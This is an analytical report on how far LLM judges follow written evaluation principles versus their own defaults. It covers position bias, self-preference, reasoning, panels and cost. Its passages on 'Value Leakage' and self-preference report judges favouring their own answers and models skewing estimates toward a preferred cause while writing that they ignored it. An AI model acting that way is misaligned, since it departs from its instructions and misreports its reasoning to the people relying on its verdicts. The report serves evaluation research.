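Suppose two judges compare the wifi refusals under "choose the less harmful answer". Neither has position bias, the noise is 0.25, and both have a margin of 0.9 in favour of the refusal with the legal warning. For the principle-led judge, 0.8 of that margin comes from the principle and 0.1 from its default. For the default-led judge, these amounts are reversed. Both judges pick that refusal 97% of the time, and two runs of either judge agree 95% of the time.

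| Instruction | Principle-led judge: margin | Picks the warning | Default-led judge: margin | Picks the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the less harmful answer | 0.9 | 97% | 0.9 | 97% |
| No principle | 0.1 | 60% | 0.8 | 96% |
| Choose the more harmful answer | −0.7 | 6% | 0.7 | 94% |

An irrelevant principle, such as "choose the answer with fewer spelling mistakes" when neither has any, should have the same effect as no principle. A developer can also keep the principle fixed and choose pairs where it conflicts with the judge's usual preference. For example, if a judge usually favors legal warnings, the developer could give it two refusals, one with a warning that reveals which hacking methods the police can't trace. A judge that follows the principle should prefer the refusal without the warning.

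None of these tests is decisive alone. A judge that was following the principle may give the same verdict after the principle is removed, because it still considers harm when judging how good an answer is.

Reversal has a different weakness, which is that a judge can pass the test while misreading the principle. For example, a judge that takes "less harmful" to mean "more polite" will pick the ruder response when asked for the more harmful one. This matters for vague principles because a judge's preferences can determine how it interprets a vague word. In the toy model, such a preference counts as part of r, and reversing the principle won't expose it. A better test for this case is to define "harmful" in a way that contradicts the judge's usual reading, then check whether its verdicts follow the definition.

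### Removing the principle

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked the same blinded answers to medical questions twice, once with five written criteria and once on overall quality alone. The two rankings agreed on the better answer in 91.5% of pairs. The paper concludes that removing the criteria changes the order only among answers that were already close in quality.

This looks like a strong default, but a principle-led judge would do the same if the criteria described what it already valued in a medical answer. A vague principle would also matter most for the close answers. A clearer result is that the written criteria barely reduced the judges' preference for their own answers. Compared with other judges' rankings, they ranked their own answers 1.26 positions too high without the criteria and 1.22 with them.

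In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) had judges score single responses with no criterion, then with only a criterion's name (such as "logicality"), then with a full description of what each score means. The table shows how well the judges' scores correlated with human scores.

| Judge | No criterion | Name only | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
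| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

The full description added almost nothing to GPT-4 Turbo's scores and 0.058 to Llama 3 8B's. Larger judges may ignore detailed instructions, or GPT-4 Turbo may already have known what "logicality" means. It did respond to the instruction, since naming the criterion improved its scores. The result fits both explanations because the descriptions gave the words their ordinary meanings. Testing a description that gave "logicality" an unusual meaning would distinguish them.

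Murugadoss and colleagues also scored responses by how predictable the text was to the model, without giving it any instructions. For Mistral, these scores correlated better with human scores (0.324) than any of its prompted verdicts did. A small judge can therefore agree with people moderately well without reading a principle, which is a reason not to treat agreement as evidence that it read one.

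### Do larger judges follow unusual principles better?

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a benchmark in which the right ranking depends on the principle. It has 1,002 ranked lists of responses and 50 principles, on matters such as jargon, tone and the use of examples. GPT-4.1 correctly ordered 82.5% of the pairs in the lists, and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano 64.3%.

This is some of the best evidence that larger judges read principles better, but it has two problems. The correct rankings come from a consensus of four AI judges, including GPT-4.1 itself, although the researchers kept only the rankings that two human checkers both accepted. A judge can also do fairly well without reading the principle. Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that scored 81.9%, and a version that saw no principles in training or testing still scored 67.4%. Guessing would score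 50%, so over half of the judge's advantage over guessing did not require a principle. Models of varying ability wrote the responses, all trying to follow the principle, so the generally better response will often have followed it better too.

Reasoning helped this judge apply principles. When Yu and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before its verdict, its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.9%. Accuracy fell most on maths prompts, by 14 points, but still fell by 7 points on safety prompts. The researchers had trained the judge to reason first, so some of the loss may come from making it work in an unfamiliar way. The principles were also clear by design, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning helps when a principle is vague.

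### Reversing the instruction

In the earlier experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversing the criterion usually left the verdict unchanged, but a companion test makes a strong default a less likely explanation. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 cases.

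A judge that misses most changes in the response can't be expected to notice changes in the criterion. Some of the failures may also come from the small model that wrote the responses. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a weak judge is insensitive to changes than that it has firm preferences.

*GRP* (2025) reversed the question to improve accuracy, and judges handled the reversal well. It asked them which of two answers was worse, then counted the other answer as the winner. With a simple prompt, every judge was 4 to 5 points more accurate than when asked which was better. If a judge had kept naming the better answer regardless of the question, its accuracy would have been inverted, for example from 80% to 20%, so these judges must have followed the direction of the question on most pairs.

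The same result shows that reversing a question can change accuracy even when the underlying standard stays the same, so a shift of a few points in a reversal test may come from the form of the question. For judges that give scores, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) proposes a related control that keeps the criteria but makes 1 the best score instead of 5. If a judge still gives good responses a 5, this reflects a habit of using high numbers for good responses rather than a preference about the responses.

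### When the criteria conflict

Researchers can make a principle vague in a controlled way by listing several criteria without ranking them. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) gave judges five criteria (completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness) and asked for a verdict on each, plus an overall verdict. Across four judges, the models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their scores for style, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

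Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly give style the most weight. The correlations alone don't establish this, because a judge's good overall impression of a response may raise its style score. *Judge Anything* (2025), which tested judges on images, audio and video as well as text, found that the judges' scores on individual criteria depended more on their overall impression than human scores did. Safety may also have correlated weakly because most models got nearly identical safety scores.

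An experiment that altered the responses gives better evidence. Rewriting them to be sarcastic lowered their overall score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each lowered it by only 13%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual error affects only one. Still, few people would choose such a large gap between the two penalties, and nothing in the instructions called for it.

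In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told judges which of two responses was better on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to interpret the responses themselves. A response won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to answer that the rules didn't decide. The prompt banned counting which response won more criteria.

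Six judges, running without reasoning, made no mistakes on pairs with a clear winner or identical results, but on the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they often named a winner anyway.

| Judge | Named a winner | Named the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-Hybrid 7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.8% | 0% |
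| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |

The last column holds 577 verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped. All of them broke the written rule by going to the response that won more criteria. Under an order-swap test alone, they would have counted in the judges' favour.

The two largest judges named the fewest winners. This may be because larger judges read more carefully, but the six judges come from different developers, so other differences between them could explain it. Size doesn't predict the steady violations, since EXAONE 32B made more of them than OLMo 7B.

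Reasoning made a much clearer difference. Pan and colleagues ran three models, including Qwen3 8B and EXAONE 32B, with reasoning on and off under the same settings. With reasoning on, the models broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. They still named the right winner whenever there was one, so they weren't just avoiding a decision. With reasoning off, they produced 376 cases where a forbidden verdict stayed the same after the swap. This is strong evidence that reasoning makes a judge follow the principle when it is an explicit rule.

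The result changed when the principle left the trade-off open. GPT-6.1 Sol, a strong reasoning judge, read the responses in 400 conflicting cases and never named a winner when it had the explicit rule. Without a rule for trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of the 400, although its own scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 cases, it didn't say what assumption it had used to decide. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. But the result is close to what the second explanation predicts, which is that the judge obeys a clear principle and fills the gaps in an unclear one with its own assumptions.

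An explicit rule doesn't help if its terms are vague. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs on which four people agreed that each response had some advantage in helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness. Even with the strict rule, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid cases, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, because each scored the responses in a way that removed the conflict, for example by finding no difference in harmlessness where the four people had found one.

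People do something similar. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to individual raters' scores in the same dataset, the result contradicted the rater's own overall verdict only 0.6% of the time. When they used the average of the other raters' scores instead, this rose to 28.8%. Reasonable people evidently differ quite a bit in how they score responses on criteria like "helpful" and "harmless", so a judge's unusual scores aren't necessarily mistakes.

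### Do larger judges favour their own answers more?

A judge's preference for its own answers is a useful test of defaults, because no ordinary principle depends on who wrote a response. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this preference even with criteria that a computer program can check. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

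Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, report that self-preference falls as judges get larger. They compared how often a judge picked its own answer with how often a panel of three other models picked it. The judge's rate exceeded the panel's by 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. For Llama 3.1, the gap was 21.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.4 at 70 billion.

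Much of this could come from poor judging. The Qwen judges compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. If the 0.5B model's answers deserved to win 5% of the time, a judge that chose at random would still pick them 50% of the time, an excess of 45 points, with no preference for its own work. The Llama figures also come from base models, which had not been trained as assistants. In a different pairing, the 8B assistant version had an excess of 0.2 points, compared with 25.6 for the base model.

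The opposite claim, that larger and more capable models often show stronger self-preference, has weaker support. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim in passing, but in its data GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than other judges did, while GLM-4-flash rated its own 90% higher. The safest conclusion is that weak judges overrate their own answers partly through error, and that there is no good evidence of a trend among strong judges.

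Reasoning doesn't seem to remove self-preference either. Chen and colleagues compared three 32-billion-parameter models built from the same base, measuring how much more often each model picked its own answers than a panel did. The excess was 2.6 points for the ordinary assistant, 4.8 for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and 0.6 for QwQ, another reasoning model. QwQ's excess could have been at most 7.6 points, because the panel already picked its answers 92.4% of the time. As a share of the largest possible excess, the three figures are 7%, 9% and 8%, so the models are about equally biased.

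*Value Leakage* tested whether an instruction can override this kind of default. Coding agents graded responses that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code scored responses labelled as Claude's higher than those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. So at least some judges can have a strong default where the principle gives no guidance, yet still follow an explicit instruction against it.

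### Preferences that firm up with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offer the most direct evidence that larger models have firmer preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models chose more decisively and had fewer cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cyclic.

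Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, but lower noise or less position bias could produce the same trends without any change in what a model prefers. A model that chose at random would produce cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in a quarter of triples, and reducing the noise around any fixed ranking removes cycles.

Because the researchers averaged each choice over both orders, position bias affects how decisive a judge looks. In the toy model, a judge with a margin of 0.6, noise of 0.25 and a position bias of 1 picks its preferred option 99.8% of the time in one order and 17% in the other. The average is 58%, which looks like near-indifference. If the position bias falls to 0.2, the average rises to 90%, and the judge seems much more decisive although its preference is no stronger. This is a realistic possibility, since position often decided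 between closely matched options in the earlier study of economic preferences.

The experiment also asked the models what they would prefer without giving them a principle to follow, so it measured something like d on its own. A larger model could have very coherent preferences and still follow a principle that conflicts with them. The findings make the second explanation more plausible for cases that a principle doesn't address, but they don't show that larger judges override principles more often.

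### Does reasoning serve a verdict the judge has already formed?

If a judge picks the winner from its own default and its reasoning only justifies that choice, longer reasoning would make the verdict look more principled without making it so. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, show that this can happen. They found a direction in the internal activity of Qwen2.5 14B that tracked both whether the model supported a statement, such as one about abortion law, and whether it accepted simple facts as true. They then pushed the model's activity along that direction.

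The push changed the model's answers, and its written reasoning changed to match. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". Asked whether toads are frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes". On the alphabet task, the push affected answers at least as strongly when the model reasoned before answering as when it answered first.

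Lu and colleagues show that a judge can use its reasoning to justify a verdict imposed from outside, so a coherent justification is poor evidence that the principle produced the verdict. Their experiment doesn't show that judges ordinarily settle on a verdict before they reason, because the researchers supplied the leaning. In the earlier experiment on a criminal indictment, models often switched sides late in their reasoning, which suggests that many verdicts are still open at that stage.

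*Value Leakage* has an example without any such intervention. In its main task, the prompt asked for the most accurate estimate of a quantity and mentioned that a donation would go to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that helped the good cause about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6 and the 50% expected of an unbiased model. GPT-5.6 could be following the instruction to be accurate more closely, or it could have a weaker preference about where the donation goes. The paper warns that its results can't separate these explanations.

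Claude Opus 4.7 kept revising its estimate towards the side that helped the good cause, so its bias grew as it reasoned. Qwen3.6's estimates already differed at the start depending on which side helped the good cause, and then changed in much the same way in both cases. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the donation, while Qwen3.6 often wrote that it was considering it.

Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than the earlier correlation between longer runs and lower bias, because the setting doesn't depend on the model's first estimate. Extra reasoning may therefore reduce the default's overall effect, even though the default influences some of the reasoning steps.

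### Is a stable default like a court's precedent?

A defender of a judge that follows its own default could say that a vague principle needs a settled reading. In law, once a court has interpreted an ambiguous rule, later courts usually follow that reading, and people can plan around it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the role of precedent in law to that of training data in AI. He adds that where precedents don't decide a case, human judges turn to values such as justice and good policy.

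The defence works reasonably well for the wifi refusals because both readings of "less harmful" are defensible. A judge that always counts a legal warning as useful gives a developer predictable labels, and switching between the readings at random would be no fairer.

The comparison to legal precedent fails when a judge keeps its verdict after the principle has changed. A precedent interprets a rule, so it no longer applies once lawmakers replace that rule with its opposite. The comparison also fails when a judge prefers its own responses, because who wrote a response is irrelevant under any reading of "less harmful".

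Even where a judge's default reading is defensible, it doesn't constrain the judge as precedent does. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, for whom the point of precedent is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with, whereas a default is whatever the judge already favours. Courts also publish their reasons, so others can challenge a bad precedent and higher courts can overrule it. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 119 verdicts without stating an assumption, which leaves others nothing to challenge. A default can also change when a developer releases a new model, without anyone deciding that it should.

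A developer could turn a judge's default into something closer to a precedent by having the judge state its assumption and adding it to the prompt if the developer approves. Pan and colleagues tested a written trade-off rule using human scores on four criteria. The rule said that no criterion could count for more than twice as much as another, which settled the cases where three criteria favoured one response and the fourth favoured the other. It produced 756 extra verdicts. Among those where the rater had named an overall winner, 3.9% contradicted the rater, compared with 0.9% of the verdicts that needed no trade-off.

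## Is a larger or longer-thinking judge better value than repeated questions?

Writing an approved assumption into the prompt adds almost nothing to the cost of a verdict. A larger judge, more reasoning, several verdicts from the same judge, or a panel of different judges can also make verdicts more consistent, but these options cost more. Which is worth paying for depends on what causes the inconsistency.

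Taking the majority verdict from repeated questions in the same order removes the noise but leaves the position bias. On the toy model's close pair, the quieter judge picks X 94% of the time when X comes first and 23% when X comes second. If a developer asks a hundred times in one order, the majority will almost always be X when X comes first and Y when X comes second.

Averaging over both orders gives X 59%. This average stays above half whenever the margin favours X, because swapping the order reverses the position bias without changing its strength. But if the margin comes from the judge's default rather than the principle, averaging won't remove it.

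| Extra spending | Position bias | Random variation | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, same judge | Cancels it | Reduces it slightly | No effect |
| Repeats in one order | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| More reasoning | Varies by model | Reduces it slightly in some tests | Unclear |
| Larger judge | Often reduces it | Varies by model | Unclear |
| Panel of different judges | Reduces it if members favour different slots | Reduces it | Reduces only the part that members don't share |

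### Asking the same judge again

To measure the effect of repetition, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA science question from o4-mini, a reasoning model. They averaged the probabilities within groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten groups of each size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias didn't change.

The first few repeats reduce error the most. Suppose a judge's squared bias is 0.09 and its variance is 0.16, for a total error of 0.25. Averaging four answers cuts the total to 0.13 and averaging sixteen cuts it to 0.10, but no number of repeats can cut it below the squared bias of 0.09.

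Yagubyan tested two small OpenAI judges and found that a single verdict matched the majority of fifty about 87% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes raised this to 90%, and taking the majority of eleven raised it to 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, it took fifteen votes to reach 90%, and fifty weren't enough for 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may still be wrong.

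*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts each judge needed before its preference between two AI systems matched that of human voters, using 23 pairs of systems on which the human preference was stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched it within 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs. Sonnet 5.5 did not match it at any number of verdicts tested on 6 pairs, Opus 5.5 on 8 and GPT-6 Luna on 16. Some of those pairs may only have needed more verdicts, but on others the judge preferred the system that people liked less, and repeating the question would only have confirmed that preference. Haiku, the cheapest of the three Claude models, also agreed with people more often than Sonnet and Opus did.

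The strongest case for repetition comes from *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), a paper from the evaluation company Composo AI. Its judges, with reasoning off, scored four responses to each question from 1 to 10, and were correct if they gave the best response the highest score. Averaging eight scores per response raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight scores per response, at 1.2 times the cost of asking GPT-5.4 once. Averaging three scores gave most of the gain.

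Much of this gain probably came from breaking ties, which the benchmark counts as wrong. GPT-5.4 gave tied scores on 20.4% of questions with one sample, but on only 4.5% with eight. If a tie earned half a point, the improvement would shrink from 9.8 percentage points to about 2. Averages of whole-number scores are rarely equal, so repetition helps a scoring judge in a way it can't help a judge that simply names the better response.

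*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) found that repeating questions barely improved yes-or-no verdicts. Models marked 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematics to Khan Academy's AI assistant. Each verdict was on whether the student had met one checklist item. Going from one vote to seven raised agreement with human raters (kappa) by less than 0.02 for all four models tested, and the overall effect wasn't statistically significant. The models already agreed with themselves almost perfectly (0.886 to 0.969 on a similar scale), so there was little random variation for extra votes to average out.

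A developer can save money by repeating only the questions that get unstable verdicts. When Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times each on 80 prompts, one judge gave the same verdict every time on 92.5% of prompts and the other on about 80%, so most of the repeats changed nothing. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) tested an algorithm that gives more repeats to items with more variable scores. It needed about 50,000 queries to reach the same error that equal repetition reached with 100,000. For preference judging, a developer could ask once with the two answers in each order and repeat only if the verdicts disagree.

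### Paying for more reasoning or a larger model

Grayzel (2026), *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that more reasoning greatly helped one judge but did not help another. The judges received an olympiad problem, a correct solution and a candidate proof, and Grayzel checked whether their pass-or-fail decisions matched those of human experts.

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs at its default setting. At its high setting it used about four times as many reasoning tokens and still agreed on 84.0%, and the cost of grading all 200 rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but the gains and losses in agreement cancelled out. Grayzel ran Gemini only once at each setting, so variation between reruns could explain the changes.

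GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, improved from 72% agreement at its minimal setting to 84% at its highest, on a different sample of 200 proofs. The minimal setting was only slightly better than failing every proof in that sample, which would have scored about 69%. At the highest setting, GPT-OSS averaged 85.1% over four runs on the main sample, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7's 85.5% in a single run. Grading 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS and $32.45 with Opus.

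Frohn also found that the benefit of reasoning depended on the model. The table shows each judge's kappa and the estimated cost of 1,000 verdicts at March 2026 prices.

| Judge | Kappa, no or minimal reasoning | Kappa, low | Kappa, high | Cost at lowest setting | Cost at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.742 | $0.27 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.763 | $0.95 | $1.85 |
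| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.763 | $3.22 | $6.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.771 | $0.67 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not available | 0.794 | 0.793 | $3.88 | $4.13 |

Across all the models, higher reasoning settings were associated with significantly better agreement. GPT-5.4 got most of its improvement from the low setting, which cost 23% more than no reasoning. But GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning came within 0.013 of GPT-5.4 at its high setting, for less than a twentieth of the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge, at about 14 times Nano's price.

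Gemini 3.1 Pro's flat results are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because the settings hardly changed how much it reasoned, as with most of the models in Kraishan's experiment. In the calls that Frohn sampled, it averaged 100 reasoning tokens at the low setting and 124 at the high setting. Gemini 3 Flash used more reasoning tokens at medium (716) than at high (417).

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that larger judges gain less from reasoning because they are already more accurate without it, and recommends using reasoning selectively. The finding fits the contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B on proofs, but not Frohn's results for the GPT-5.4 family, where the largest model gained most.

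Both grading tasks had much clearer standards than "choose the less harmful answer". The proof judges could compare each step with a correct solution, and the school-mathematics judges had a checklist with examples. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points on proofs, but extra reasoning made its verdicts only slightly more consistent on SAGE's close pairs. The two experiments are only roughly comparable because they used different ranges of settings and different measures.

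### Panels and debates

Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three judges on SAGE. One combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, and the other combined three weaker models. The panels' combined verdicts scored 2% to 15% better than their best single judge on the two consistency measures, with the largest gains for the weaker panel on the easy set.

On the hard set, the gains were only 2% to 4%. The weaker panel's instability fell from 0.415 to 0.400, still far above the 0.250 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Choosing a better judge therefore improved consistency on close pairs much more than adding two more weak judges.

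Debates usually made verdicts less stable. Feng and colleagues had copies of one model argue in different roles, such as critic and scientist, before giving a verdict. With Qwen3 4B, instability rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on the easy set and from 0.386 to 0.651 on the hard set. With Qwen3 30B, it rose from 0.180 to 0.261 on the easy set but fell from 0.649 to 0.518 on the hard set. That improvement is doubtful, because the 0.649 apparently comes from verdicts without explanations. When the same judge gave explanations without debating, its instability was 0.413, lower than the debate's 0.518. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the speaking order didn't solve the problem in the configurations tested.

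Panels are often poor value for accuracy too, because their members share mistakes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on safety pairs, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten equally correlated judges would be worth 1.6, and no number of them could exceed 1.7. The formula describes how much averaging reduces variance, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

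Strong and weak judges make more independent errors when mixed. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, the panel's majority-vote accuracy on safety pairs rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 71% individually, so the eleven-judge panel was about as accurate as one of those three models alone.

In Kohli's study, the best of nine judges also outscored the majority vote of all nine on RewardBench, 95.5% to 92.7%. But finding the best judge requires trusted labels. A developer without them may still prefer a panel, which gives some protection against choosing a bad judge.

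On proofs, three cheap judges voting together cost about five times as much as GPT-OSS-120B alone and agreed with the experts slightly less often. Grayzel also ran GPT-OSS three times and combined the verdicts. A majority vote scored 84.7%, no better than a typical single run, but passing a proof only when all three runs passed it scored 88.8%. The stricter rule helped because GPT-OSS tended to pass too many proofs, which Grayzel could detect only because human grades were available.

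### A budget for 10,000 pairs

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the cost of collecting 5,003 verdicts from each of several judges in September 2026. The judges applied written criteria to essays, dialogues and other texts. Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without writing any text, cost $0.063 in total. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev, or 36 times as much with high reasoning effort, and GPT-5.6 Terra cost 233 times as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much as Jev, Gemini 3.1 Pro 984 times and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 66 times.

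The estimates below assume that each preference verdict costs the same as one of these verdicts, with no discounts for bulk or repeated prompts. They also assume that 30% of pairs get conflicting verdicts when the order of the two responses is swapped, which is realistic for close pairs.

| Plan | Verdicts | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, one order | 10,000 | $4 |
| Luna, both orders | 20,000 | $7 |
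| Luna, both orders, high reasoning | 20,000 | $9 |
| Luna, both orders, then six more verdicts on conflicting pairs | 38,000 | $14 |
| Luna, four times in each order | 80,000 | $29 |
| Terra, both orders | 20,000 | $59 |
| Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both orders | 60,000 | $106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, both orders | 20,000 | $248 |

Comparing two long responses could easily cost several times these figures, but the ranking of the plans should change little. Asking in both orders is the obvious first step, since it adds about $4 and cancels most position bias. Repeating only the conflicting pairs adds another $7. Eight verdicts from Luna on every pair cost half as much as two from Terra.

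Terra would be worth its higher price if it applied the principle better, but the price alone isn't evidence that it does. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the more expensive judges repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors, about the same share as the cheaper ones. Some of those errors may come from disagreements with human raters over vague criteria.

To compare judges under its own principle, a developer needs some human labels. Labeling 300 close pairs would measure each judge's accuracy to within about five percentage points. At the pace of SAGE's annotators, this would take about 52 hours and cost roughly $1,560 at an assumed $30 an hour, far more than any plan in the table. Checking Luna for a strong default by judging 500 pairs in both orders under a reversed principle would cost about 40 cents.
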